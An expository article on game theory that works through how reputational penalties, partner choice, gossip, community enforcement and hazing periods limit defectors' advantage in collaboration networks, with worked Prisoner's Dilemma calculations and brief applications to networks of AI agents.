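# Reputational penalties in collaboration networks and the advantage of defectors

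## Defection, reputation and runaway advantage

When several parties work together, each can often do better by taking the benefits and leaving the burdens to the others. Researchers in game theory, biology and the social sciences call a party that does this a defector, and use "agent" for anything that makes such choices, whether a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. The defector gains immediately and may be able to use that gain to win more later. But if others learn of the defection, they can refuse to help the defector or stop working with it. The defector's reputational penalty is the future payoff it loses because others know it defected.

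People have long asked whether reputational penalties keep defectors in human societies from getting further and further ahead. The same question now applies to groups of AI agents that trade and work with one another. Answering it requires defining terms carefully, because researchers use "reputation" in more than one sense, and "limiting an advantage" can mean at least four things.

### The game and the network

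The usual model of a single collaboration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are T (temptation) for a player who defects against a cooperator, R (reward) for each of two cooperators, P (punishment) for each of two defectors, and S (the sucker's payoff) for a cooperator whose partner defects. Robert Axelrod set T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 in his computer tournaments in the 1980s.

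| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Agent defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, give the two conditions that make this game a dilemma. The first is T > R > P > S. A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), but if both defect they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. The second is 2R > T + S, which means that players earn more by always cooperating (3 a round each) than by taking turns exploiting each other (an average of 2.5). Other studies use different numbers but usually keep the same order. Models of reputation often use a special case, the donation game, in which a cooperator incurs a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b and a defector does nothing,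 so that T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

When agents interact repeatedly, a defector can outscore its partner and still do worse than cooperators elsewhere in the population. The Tit for Tat strategy cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. An agent that defects against it for ten rounds earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while Tit for Tat earns 9. Two cooperators paired with each other earn 30 each over the same ten rounds.

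Axelrod ranked the entries by average payoff across all matches, and Tit for Tat won both of his tournaments. Knight and colleagues restored the surviving code of the 63 entries to the second tournament and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs and averaged 2.88 points a move, close to the 3 earned by unbroken cooperation, although the original field was especially favourable to it. The format also favours retaliation, because matches averaged 151 moves and nobody could leave. An agent that can exploit a new cooperator every round earns 5 points each time, or 50 in ten rounds, and its former partners cannot retaliate.

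Agents can walk away from a partner only if they have somewhere else to go, so later models place the game on a collaboration network, the set of agents and the ties along which they repeatedly work together. In *Cooperation in Evolving Social Networks* (Hanaki, Peterhansl and colleagues, 2007), each agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with all its current partners, adds up the payoffs and subtracts a cost for keeping the ties. Either agent can cut a tie alone, but both must agree to form one. An agent's income therefore depends on how many partners it has as well as how they treat it. With Axelrod's payoffs, and leaving out the cost of ties, a defector with four cooperating partners earns 20 points a round, a cooperator with the same partners earns 12, and a defector with no partners earns nothing. Some AI systems can also be described as collaboration networks. *Emergence of Preferential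 Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) treats groups of agents built on large language models as artificial societies whose members repeatedly choose collaborators and settle into lasting patterns of communication.

### Refused help and lost partners

A bad reputation can harm an agent in two ways. In *The benefits of being seen to help others*, Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021) carefully distinguish the two because much of the literature conflates them.

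Under indirect reciprocity, agents help those known to have helped others and refuse those who have not. Suppose A gives up c to help B, and C hears of it. C later gives up the same amount to give A a benefit b, so A gains overall if b is larger than c. A defector forgoes this benefit. It still meets partners, but they now defect against it, so it earns 1 instead of 5 under Axelrod's payoffs.

Partner choice, the freedom to drop a collaborator and pick another, excludes defectors before joint work begins. Agents watch who is helpful, and the helpful ones pair off for work that benefits both. Defectors must work with other defectors or go without a partner.

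The two penalties also differ in their effects on the agents who impose them. An agent that refuses to help a defector keeps what it would have given, but onlookers who notice only the refusal may take it for a defector as well. An agent that chooses a better partner avoids this risk and benefits from the choice. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled agents that could give to anyone in their group or to no one, and found almost maximal cooperation. With helpers and recipients paired at random, cooperation and defection alternated in cycles. However, as Hanaki and colleagues point out, an agent that one partner has dropped can escape the punishment by finding another.

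### Reputation and first-hand experience

Whether a defector can exploit its next partner depends on what that partner knows about it. First-hand experience is what an agent knows about a partner from its own dealings with it. Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that reaches agents who were not its partners at the time. Roberts and colleagues also limit the word to what third parties observe or hear as gossip, but acknowledge that some authors use it to include what a partner learns first-hand. Tsvetkova (2021), in *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, uses a broad definition that includes direct observation, gossip and central rating systems.

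Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*, combine direct experience and third-party information in one model, where λ is the probability that an agent takes a co-player's dealings with others into account. If Bob defects against Alice, cooperates with Charlie and then meets Alice again, her view of him depends on λ. When λ is 0, she considers only their own last encounter and treats him as a defector, but when λ is 1, she considers his most recent act towards anyone and treats him as a cooperator. Returning like for like is therefore Tit for Tat when λ is 0 and a simple form of indirect reciprocity when λ is 1. Third-party information can also help a defector, since cooperating once with Charlie can be enough for Alice to treat Bob as a cooperator.

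Hübner and colleagues prove that either kind of information, or any mixture of the two, can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium, meaning a state in which no single agent gains by changing its strategy. Their proof establishes that such states exist, but not whether a population will reach one or how much a defector gains in the meantime.

A defector gains much more when cooperators rely on first-hand experience than when they share news of defections. Suppose a population has 99 cooperators and one defector, and every pair meets once. The cooperators cooperate with anyone they don't know to have defected. If they have only first-hand experience, each learns about the defector only by losing to it, and the defector collects 5 from each of the 99, or 495. A cooperator earns 294. If everyone hears of the first defection immediately, the defector gets 5 from its first victim and 1 from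 each of the other 98, for a total of 103. If the others refuse even to meet it, it gets only the first 5. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* describes the main benefit of reputation as letting cooperators identify free-riders before losing anything to them. It adds that the value of a good reputation depends on the size of the population, how reliably news travels and how many interactions are still to come.

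People do not always act on information about how a partner has treated others. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* describes an experiment in which participants learned how a partner had behaved in earlier Prisoner's Dilemmas, both towards them and towards somebody else. The partner's behaviour towards them affected whether they trusted that partner (an odds ratio of 2.77), but behaviour towards the other person had no detectable effect (1.04). This is one laboratory study, and participants withheld trust in only 12% of decisions. If the pattern holds more widely, reputation mainly protects people from strangers, and an agent that treats its established partners well could exploit newcomers without losing those partners.

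First-hand experience and information passed on by others can even push cooperation in opposite directions. In the model of Hanaki and colleagues, an agent that meets a friend of a friend learns from their common partner what the other did last, while an agent that meets a stranger relies only on its general level of trust. In a regression on 20,000 simulations with costly ties, cooperation was higher when agents changed partners more readily. Agents need only first-hand experience to cut a bad tie. Passing on information about friends of friends was associated with slightly less cooperation. Hanaki and colleagues explain the model's behaviour by a trade-off: close circles protect the cooperators inside them, but cooperation spreads through a large population only if agents also take chances on strangers. They warn that a regression on a nonlinear model supports only qualitative conclusions.

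In many models of exclusion, agents act only on first-hand experience. They leave partners who cheated them but don't warn anyone else. Results from these models are evidence of how effective leaving is, and they apply to gossip and ratings only by analogy.

### When a lead feeds itself

A runaway advantage is a lead that grows by itself because it makes further gains larger or more likely. The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma do not produce one on their own, since T is 5 in every round, however rich the defector has become. An agent that defects once and then returns to cooperation with a forgiving partner gains T − R = 2 over its cooperating peers, and its lead stays at 2. An agent that finds a new victim every round gains 2 each time, so its lead grows at a constant rate and reaches 40 after 20 rounds.

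A runaway advantage therefore requires some way for payoff to produce further payoff. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one possible feedback loop among AI agents, in which capable agents strike better bargains and spend the proceeds on computing power that makes them more capable. Experiments support the step from capability to better bargains, but the loop as a whole remains an extrapolation. Imitation is another possible mechanism. In Hanaki and colleagues' model, agents copy the highest-earning player they can see, themselves included, so successful defectors lead others to defect. Defection may then keep spreading even if no individual defector keeps pulling ahead.

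Information about reputation can shrink a defector's lead, but it can also enlarge the lead of agents who already have a good reputation. These agents attract more interactions, collect more favourable signals from them and so entrench their position, whatever the quality of their work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this "reputation capture". The sociologist Robert Merton described the same pattern among scientists as the Matthew effect.

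A toy calculation makes the contest between gain and penalty concrete. Let a lead grow each round by a share a of its size, because the agent puts it to use, and shrink by a share p, because partners refuse or leave. After t rounds the lead is

$$L_t = L_0\,(1 + a - p)^t$$

With a = 0.10, the lead grows to 6.7 times its original size over 20 rounds if there is no penalty, but shrinks to about 0.36 of its original size if p = 0.15. The table compares these cases with a one-off gain and a lead that grows by a steady 0.5 a round, all starting from a lead of 5.

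| Lead after | 0 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Steady lead (+0.5 a round) | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |
| Runaway (a = 0.10, p = 0) | 5 | 8.1 | 13.0 | 33.6 |
| Runaway with penalty (a = 0.10, p = 0.15) | 5 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The lead shrinks only if p exceeds a. With a penalty of 0.05, it grows more slowly but still reaches 2.7 times its original size by round 20. Delay also helps the defector. If ten rounds pass before anyone hears of the defection and a penalty of 0.15 then applies, the lead at round 20 is still about one and a half times its original size. Holding both shares constant is a simplification. The gain may taper off as victims run out, and the penalty may weaken if an agent becomes so rich that its partners would lose too much by dropping it.

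Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, offer a more general test of whether a process drives apart two cases that start out almost the same. They use the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which the logarithm of a tiny gap grows. If it is positive, small differences grow. The equivalent in the toy model is the natural logarithm of 1 + a − p, about +0.095 without the penalty and −0.051 with it. Bask and Bask stress that a positive exponent can occur with low or high inequality. The gap is still small when a runaway has just begun, and a large gap may have existed from the start without growing. A runaway also doesn't have to continue without limit.

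Telling a runaway from a steady lead is harder than the table suggests. After five rounds the two leads are 8.1 and 7.5, which would look alike in noisy data. Longer records do not remove the difficulty. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023), in *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records*, prove that for any model in which agents differ only in fixed talent, there is a model without talent, in which past results shape future ones, that yields exactly the same statistics over time. No statistical test on such records can therefore separate the two explanations. Their simplest case is an urn with one black and one red ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, so each black ball drawn, which counts as a success, makes the next success more likely. After three successes in a row, four of the five balls are black, and the chance of a fourth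 success is 4/5. In the matching talent model, each agent has a fixed chance of success, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among agents who have succeeded three times in a row, the chance of a fourth success is also 4/5, because those agents tend to be the more talented ones.

A widening gap in observed earnings does not establish that defectors have a runaway advantage, since the agents at the top may just be better at what they do. Simulations avoid this problem because the programmer wrote the rule that produces the payoffs. Experimenters can avoid it by giving randomly chosen agents an early advantage.

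### What would count as a limit

Suppose that a penalty does bite. Researchers might then report any of four things, and each calls for a different measurement.

They might find that no strategy takes over the population. For this they count how many agents follow each strategy over time and see whether several persist. Or they might find that payoffs have become less unequal, which is a fall in dispersion. Tsvetkova, like many others, measures dispersion with the Gini coefficient. For n agents with payoffs x₁ to xₙ and average payoff x̄, it is

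$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The numerator adds up the differences between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice. The result is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when a single agent in a large population has everything. With only four agents, the highest possible value is 0.75. Doubling all payoffs leaves the coefficient unchanged, so it is useful for comparing experiments with payoffs in different units. But adding the same amount to every payoff lowers it, so the Gini can fall as a population grows richer through cooperation, even if the defector's lead in points stays the same.

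The Gini coefficient also does not show who is ahead. Suppose three cooperators and one defector earn 20, 20, 20 and 40. The average is 25, the differences sum to 120, and G = 120/800 = 0.15. If the defection becomes known and the four earn 30, 30, 30 and 10 instead, all three figures stay the same. The defector now earns a third of a cooperator's income instead of twice as much, but a study that measured only dispersion would report no effect.

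The change does appear in correspondence, the degree to which payoffs follow cooperative behaviour. Tsvetkova measures it as the correlation between the share of rounds in which an agent cooperated and its final payoff. In the example it goes from −1 to +1. She argues that which of the two measures matters more depends on how one regards defection. If circumstances push agents into it, the spread of payoffs is the natural concern. If they choose it freely, it is more troubling that defectors end up better off than cooperators. The correlation ignores the size of the reward, so payoffs of 26, 26, 26 and 22 also give +1, with a Gini of only 0.03. It is also undefined when everyone cooperates equally often.

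Finally, agents may change places over time, which limits how far any one of them gets ahead. Two players who take turns exploiting each other earn 5 and 0 in one round, then 0 and 5 in the next. The Gini coefficient is 0.5 in each round, the maximum for two agents, but 0 over both rounds together. Both players still earn less than they would by cooperating throughout. To detect such changes, researchers have to follow individual agents, for instance by comparing their ranks early and late in a run.

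These outcomes need not occur together, and some conflict. Where agents copy whoever earns most, a penalty that reliably leaves cooperators better off than defectors will tend to eliminate defection, so one strategy still takes over. Cooperators and defectors can coexist only if neither earns more than the other for long, and when their average payoffs are equal, the correlation between cooperation and payoff is zero.

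## When losing partners costs more than cheating gains

A reputational penalty deters an agent from defecting only if the agent expects to lose more from the penalty than it gains by defecting. The gain is immediate and equals T − R, or 2 points with Axelrod's payoffs. The loss depends on how many rounds remain, how many of them the agent will play with partners who know that it defected, and whether it can leave those partners and start again elsewhere.

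### From one partner to many

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ that they play another. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. An agent that keeps cooperating expects R/(1 − δ) points in total. An agent that defects gets T now and P in every later round, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Defection does not pay if

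$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With Axelrod's payoffs the threshold is 0.5, at which the pair plays two rounds on average. The same condition can be written as

$$T-R \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(R-P)$$

Here δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of further rounds and R − P is the loss in each of them. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) gives a general version for groups in which everyone sees everything, and notes that the required δ does not rise with group size.

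In most groups, though, agents see only part of what goes on. Suppose an agent has n partners and meets one of them at random each round. If it defects, its victim defects against it from then on, and so does a share q of the other n − 1 partners, who have heard the news. The rest carry on cooperating. The agent now loses R − P only when it meets somebody who knows, so the condition becomes

$$T-R \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{1+q(n-1)}{n}\cdot(R-P)$$

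The table gives the lowest δ that satisfies it with Axelrod's payoffs.

| Share of other partners who hear (q) | 10 partners | 100 partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In a large group, defection becomes much less attractive even if only a few partners hear about it. If an agent has 100 partners who never talk to each other, it must expect to play about 100 rounds for defection to stop being worthwhile. If one in ten of the other partners hears about the defection, about ten rounds are enough.

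News also has to spread quickly. Suppose all ten partners eventually hear, but only the victim knows for the first five rounds after the defection. The required δ then rises from 0.50 to about 0.76, and the agent can also exploit others during those rounds. Wolitzky lists Raub and Weesie (1990) among several works showing that agents have stronger reasons to cooperate in networks that spread information faster.

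### Why the condition can be too lenient

The formula compares steady cooperation with a single defection. When only some partners hear of a defection, an agent may do better by defecting repeatedly, because each further defection turns fewer additional partners against it. With ten partners and q = 0.5, the first defection gains 2 points and turns 5.5 partners against the agent on average. A second, against a partner who has not yet heard, also gains 2 points but turns only about 2.75 more partners, since many of those who hear the second report already knew about the first.

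This can make constant defection better than cooperation even when a single defection is not. At δ = 0.65, the formula is just satisfied and a single defection is slightly worse than none, but an agent that defects in every round expects 9.1 points in total, compared with 8.6 for one that always cooperates. Deterring the persistent defector takes a δ of about 0.70. These figures assume that each report reaches each partner independently with probability one half. The problem disappears if no reports spread, because each partnership is then a separate game and the second defection is penalized as much as the first. It also disappears if every report reaches every partner, because the defector then has nobody left to exploit.

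Sharing news adds much less deterrence if the agent can cheat all its partners at once. An agent that works with all n partners every round can defect against them together, gaining n(T − R) and losing n(R − P) in each later round. The number of partners cancels out, and the threshold is 0.5 whether or not the partners talk to one another. Bernheim and Whinston proved this in 1990 for firms that compete in several markets, and Wolitzky extends the argument to networks. News deters most when an agent meets its partners one at a time, so that it can exploit only one before the others hear.

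Bernheim and Whinston's result assumes identical games. If the games differ, a relationship with little temptation to defect can help protect one with a lot. Suppose δ is 0.5, so the agent expects one further round, and R − P is 2 in each of two relationships. If defecting gains 1 in the first and 2.6 in the second, the agent will defect in the second when the two are separate, because it would lose only 2. If a defection in either ends cooperation in both, the agent can gain at most 3.6 and would lose 4.

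Partners who hear of a defection may also choose to overlook it. In Karlan and colleagues' 2009 model of informal lending, which Wolitzky reviews, a borrower who defaults can pay third parties to stay on good terms with her. Suppose she would gain 4 by defaulting, her relationship with the lender is worth 2 to her, and her relationship with a mutual friend is worth 5. Losing both would cost her 7, which is enough to deter her. But if the friend's own tie to the lender is worth only 1 to him, she can pay him 1 to make up for losing it. Defaulting then costs her 3, so she comes out ahead even though the friend knows she defaulted. Counting the people who hear of a defection therefore overstates the penalty when some of them would lose more by dropping the defector than by staying.

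### Enforcement by a whole community

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only its own experience. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) describes the mechanism. An even number of players pair off at random each round. They see what happens in their own match, but cannot recognise their partners or observe other matches. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone whose partner defects will defect in every later round.

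A single defection therefore spreads. The victim defects against its next partner, that partner does the same, and eventually someone defects against the first defector. The number of defecting players grows roughly exponentially at first, which shortens the delay. If it doubled every round, defection would reach 1,000 players in about ten rounds and a million in about twenty.

This mechanism can deter a first defection, but it does little to shrink a lead that a defector already has. Everyone in the community, innocent or guilty, ends up with the payoff P, and the first defector keeps its gain. The penalty is not reputational in the sense used here, because nobody learns who defected first.

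Contagious punishment also has two weaknesses, which Pei describes. First, a player who has just suffered the first defection may prefer to keep cooperating, since this slows the spread of defection and preserves some of the value of cooperation. Kandori's result avoids this problem by requiring the loss from being exploited to be large compared with the temptation to defect, but the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows. In Axelrod's game, the loss (P − S) is only 1, while the temptation (T − R) is 2. Second, a single mistake is enough to end cooperation permanently.

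In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, Ellison (1994) dealt with both problems by making the punishment milder. In one version, everyone sees a random public signal after each round, which sometimes triggers an amnesty, and everybody cooperates again. The probability of an amnesty is set so that a player is just indifferent between cooperating and starting a wave of defection. Once a wave has begun, joining it is the better choice, because one more defector makes less difference when there are already several. Ellison then obtained the same result without the signal by treating the rounds as several interleaved games, so that a defection in one doesn't affect the others. With either method, sufficiently patient players can cooperate in any Prisoner's Dilemma, and errors do little harm if they are rare enough.

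Players who always defect are a more serious threat to cooperation than occasional errors. Wolitzky reports a result, obtained with Takuo Sugaya, for populations in which each player has some fixed chance, however small, of being such a player. If partners cannot recognise one another and the population is large enough, average payoffs stay close to those of universal defection, no matter how patient the other players are. This happens because one more defector barely changes what everyone else observes. An ordinary player can always defect and the population will hardly react, so the threat of collective punishment no longer deters defection.

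Recognising partners helps if each pair meets often, because each pair can then enforce its own cooperation. But in a population of 1,000 whose members expect to play 100 rounds, most pairs never meet. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that cooperation fails here too, because a player who learns one partner's action per round cannot keep track of the rest of the population quickly enough. In a large enough population, cooperation still fails if players also receive a fixed number of reports on others. Gossip restores cooperation when partners tell each other what they think of everyone else, because the amount of information then grows with the population.

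### How often a partner must know

Indirect reciprocity gives a simpler condition, one that does not depend on how long the agents play. In the donation game, with cost c and benefit b, suppose a population helps everyone except known defectors, and let q now be the chance that a partner knows an agent's reputation. A cooperator among other cooperators receives b and pays c in each round. A defector pays nothing, but receives b only when its partner does not know about it, which gives it (1 − q)b on average. The cooperator does better if b − c exceeds (1 − q)b, or

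$$q > \frac{c}{b}$$

In the model of indirect reciprocity that the biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1998, cooperators do better than defectors only if q, the probability that a partner knows an agent's reputation, exceeds the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, q must be more than a third. In the general Prisoner's Dilemma, the same reasoning gives q > (T − R)/(T − P), which is the threshold for a single pair with q in place of δ, the probability that the pair meets again. A defector whose partners know its reputation half the time therefore fares the same as one whose only partner has an even chance of meeting it again. The rule compares agents who never change their behavior, and it leaves out errors and the question of how to judge someone who refuses to help a defector.

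Whether real systems reach the necessary q depends partly on how willing people are to report. Janssen (2006), in *Evolution of Cooperation when Feedback to Reputation Scores is Voluntary*, simulated 100 agents who could look at a stranger's score and decline to play. When everyone left feedback, agents learned whom to trust once the scores covered about 25 past encounters. When feedback was voluntary, cooperation varied widely with the rate of reporting. It was highest when agents reported every defection but never reported cooperation, because positive reports let frequent defectors offset their bad marks and stay in the market. Janssen concluded that scores alone were unlikely to produce high cooperation on a site such as eBay, where only about half of buyers and sellers left feedback in the data he cites.

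### Defectors who move on

So far the defector has stayed where its victims can find it. If it can leave, patience may no longer restrain it. Suppose an agent defects, spends w rounds earning o points each while it looks for a new partner who knows nothing about it, and then defects again. Its average payoff per round is (T + w·o)/(1 + w), and for a patient agent this plan fails only if

$$\frac{T+w\,o}{1+w} < R$$

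| Rounds between victims (w) | Earns 0 while waiting | Earns 1 | Earns 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Cooperation earns 3 per round. A defector that finds a new victim immediately always earns more, whatever the value of δ. If it has to wait and earns nothing in the meantime, one idle round removes its advantage. If it earns 2 per round while waiting, removing the advantage takes three idle rounds. Success may therefore make an agent harder to deter, for instance if it can use earlier gains to join a new group sooner.

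In Shapiro and Stiglitz's 1984 model of the labour market, which Wolitzky treats as the origin of this line of work, firms dismiss workers they catch shirking. Dismissal is a threat only because finding another job takes time and the wage is worth more than being unemployed. If dismissed workers could immediately start elsewhere at the same wage, they would have no reason not to shirk.

On the internet, a defector can change its name and stay in the same market. Friedman and Resnick studied such "cheap pseudonyms" in 2001. As Wolitzky explains, an agent can never do worse under its old name than a newcomer does, since it can always become one. The penalty for a bad reputation is therefore at most the difference between an established member's prospects and a newcomer's. To increase the penalty, the community has to treat newcomers worse, including honest ones. Friedman and Resnick proved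 that if players sometimes make mistakes, this limits what the community can earn, however patient its members are. A simple system of dues, in which newcomers always cooperate and established members sometimes defect against them, comes close to that limit.

### Starting small

New partners can also make losing a partner worse for a cheater by not trusting each other straight away. In a model Wolitzky works through, agents find a new partner as soon as they leave the old one, and nobody can check a stranger's past. If new partners cooperated from the first round, a defector would earn T with each one. So partners defect for the first few rounds, then cooperate, and part if either breaks the pattern. Anyone who cheats must repeat the unproductive opening rounds with someone new.

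With Axelrod's payoffs, one such round is not quite enough to deter defection. An agent that defects after cooperation has begun earns 5, then 1 in the next opening round, for an average of 3, the same as cooperating. Because the 5 comes first, the defector is slightly better off. Two opening rounds lower its average to 2.3. An honest agent loses about 4 points over its lifetime to those two rounds, which is a lot if it expects ten rounds and could otherwise have earned 30, but very little if it expects a hundred and could have earned 300.

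Agents also have less reason to cheat and move on when starting a new partnership is expensive or risky. Carmichael and MacLeod, whom Wolitzky cites, interpret ceremonial gifts at the start of a relationship, such as wedding rings, as payments that would be expensive to repeat with each new partner. Ghosh and Ray found that a moderate number of agents without partners who always defect can help sustain cooperation, because an agent that leaves a good partner may meet one of them next. Leaving is safe if there are very few such defectors, while cooperating with any stranger is a mistake if there are very many.

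Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, ask how to design the opening phase, which they call a hazing period, so that players lose as little as possible. All players follow an agreed sequence of actions, and if one partner deviates, the other leaves and both start the sequence again with someone new. They argue that no harsher punishment is possible, because the offender would leave to avoid it. They think the problem is especially relevant to AI agents such as trading bots, which may be able to hide their identities more easily than people can.

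The main example has a defecting action and two levels of cooperation. Mutual defection gives each player 4, modest cooperation 5 and full cooperation 8. A player who defects gets 11 against a modest cooperator and 14 against a full cooperator. If new partners defect for one round and then cooperate fully, a player who repeatedly cheats at full cooperation and finds a new partner averages (4 + 14)/2 = 9, more than the 8 from continued cooperation. Adding a round of modest cooperation in between lowers the cheater's average to (4 + 5 + 14)/3, or about 7.7, so cheating no longer does better. In general, very patient players will keep cooperating if, at every step, they would lose more by repeating the opening rounds with a new partner than they would gain by defecting. Here, repeating both opening rounds loses (8 − 4) + (8 − 5) = 7 points relative to full cooperation, while defecting gains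 14 − 8 = 6.

Finding the sequence that works with the least lost payoff is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case, although Berker and Conitzer's algorithms ran quickly in practice. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) extends the analysis to games where the two players have different payoffs. The problem is again NP-hard in general, but the paper gives a workable algorithm for sequences that lead to the highest combined payoff.

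Agents who learn by imitation may not settle on the sequence that loses the least payoff. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, modelled a very large population in which strategies spread when they earn more than average. They prove that some cooperative sequence can be stable if and only if δ exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), provided the hazing can last as long as necessary. The same threshold applies to a single pair that cannot separate, and it equals 0.5 with Axelrod's payoffs. Shorter hazing requires more patient agents; with two rounds, δ must exceed about 0.62.

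Russell and colleagues then simulated 100,000 starting populations with sequences of up to seven distinct steps. The populations tended to end up with more hazing than they needed. The most efficient sequence cooperates as early as it safely can, which makes it vulnerable to the many sequences that defect a little later. Populations settled on it less often as the permitted length increased. Accidental break-ups add to the hazing because honest partners must go through it again. With Axelrod's payoffs, no cooperative sequence is stable if partners who are behaving as agreed separate by accident in at least half of all rounds. The model assumes that everyone can meet everyone, so it does not show how the same learning would work on a network.

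### Partners as something to lose

On a network, an agent can have much to lose even if new partners trust it from the first round. *Cooperation in Anonymous Dynamic Social Networks* (Immorlica, Lucier and Rogers, 2011) models agents that have no traceable identity and whose only penalty for defecting is losing partners. Each agent can propose a fixed number of ties to strangers and replaces any that end, but it gains further ties only when others propose them. Agents drop partners that defect and keep those that cooperate. A cooperator therefore accumulates partners as it ages, while a defector loses all of its partners every round and never has more than a newcomer.

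Whether losing partners deters cheating depends on the temptation to defect and on the agent's chance of surviving to the next round. In the model, an agent gains 1 per partner from mutual cooperation, gains 0 from mutual defection and loses b when exploited. If defecting against a cooperator yields 1.5 and b is 0.5, a fully cooperative population is stable once the survival probability exceeds about 0.82. If defecting yields more than 2, full cooperation cannot last at any survival probability. With a yield of 2.2, a survival probability of 0.95 and agents who keep to one behaviour for life, about 70% cooperate and the rest defect, and both groups receive the same payoff. Universal defection is also always stable, so cooperation never spreads in a population that starts with too few cooperators.

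Immorlica and colleagues found that, in their model, an agent never gains by planning to collect trusting partners over time, cheat them all in a single round and return under a new name. Doing this can benefit a cooperator who has been unlucky and has few partners beyond those it sought out itself, because it can replace these quickly. Partners who came to it over many rounds take longer to replace, so a well-connected agent has the most to lose. Agents in the model also have a reason to be wary of strangers who approach them. Defectors have to look for a full set of new partners every round, so they make more than their share of the proposals.

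## Why reputation can keep several strategies in play

In the network model of Immorlica and colleagues, cooperators and defectors can coexist because both earn the same. Reputation can produce a similar balance because looking up a partner's record takes time or money, which is worth spending only when defectors are common. As defectors disappear, agents stop checking, and defecting becomes profitable again. Biologists call this feedback negative frequency dependence, meaning that a strategy earns less relative to its rivals as it becomes more common.

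### When checking stops paying

Suppose buyers deal with sellers. A buyer can trust a seller, or pay m = 0.1 to look up its record and so avoid losing 2 if the seller is a defector. If a share d of sellers defect, a check saves 2d on average, so it pays only when d is above 0.1/2, or 5%. A seller that defects earns 2 more than an honest one if the buyer trusts it, and 6 less if the buyer checks. If a share v of buyers check, a defector's average advantage over an honest seller is

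$$2(1-v) - 6v = 2 - 8v$$

which is positive only while fewer than 25% of buyers check.

| | Fewer than 25% check | More than 25% check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% defect | Checking falls, defection rises | Both fall |
| More than 5% defect | Both rise | Checking rises, defection falls |

When 5% of sellers defect and 25% of buyers check, nobody gains by switching. A harsher penalty reduces defection only temporarily. If a defector loses 18 to a checker instead of 6, defection falls at first, but buyers then check less, and the balance returns to 5% of sellers defecting, with only 10% of buyers checking. Lowering the cost of a check does reduce defection at the balance point. If a check costs 0.02, buyers gain from checking as soon as 1% of sellers defect.

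Strategies that coexist at such an equilibrium must earn the same on average. If defectors earned more than honest sellers, others would copy them, and buyers would check more until the difference disappeared. Individuals can still end up with very different totals. A defector gains 2 in three deals out of four and loses 6 in the other, so two defectors may be 8 points apart after a single deal. After 100 independent deals, their totals typically lie about 35 points above or below the average. Early luck matters even more if buyers refuse to deal again with anyone they catch. Average payoffs are equal only between strategies in the same role, so buyers need not be as well off as sellers.

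The population may never reach the balance. Going round the table from the top left, defection rises, then both defection and checking rise, then defection falls, then both fall. The replicator equation is a common model of this, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Under that equation, the two shares in this example circle the balance point forever, averaging 5% and 25% over a full cycle. The swings grow if agents react to out-of-date figures and shrink if agents occasionally switch strategies at random.

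A related pattern can appear within a single long relationship. Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, modelled a receiver who can trust a sender or pay to check, and a sender whose deceptions come to light only if the receiver checks. In equilibrium the receiver checks when its confidence in the sender's honesty is low enough, and the sender deceives only when it thinks the receiver is not very vigilant. Each check that finds an honest act raises the receiver's confidence, so checking tapers off. Detected deceptions then cluster after bursts of checking, partly because nobody detects anything between the bursts. The date of a scandal may therefore be a poor guide to when the cheating took place.

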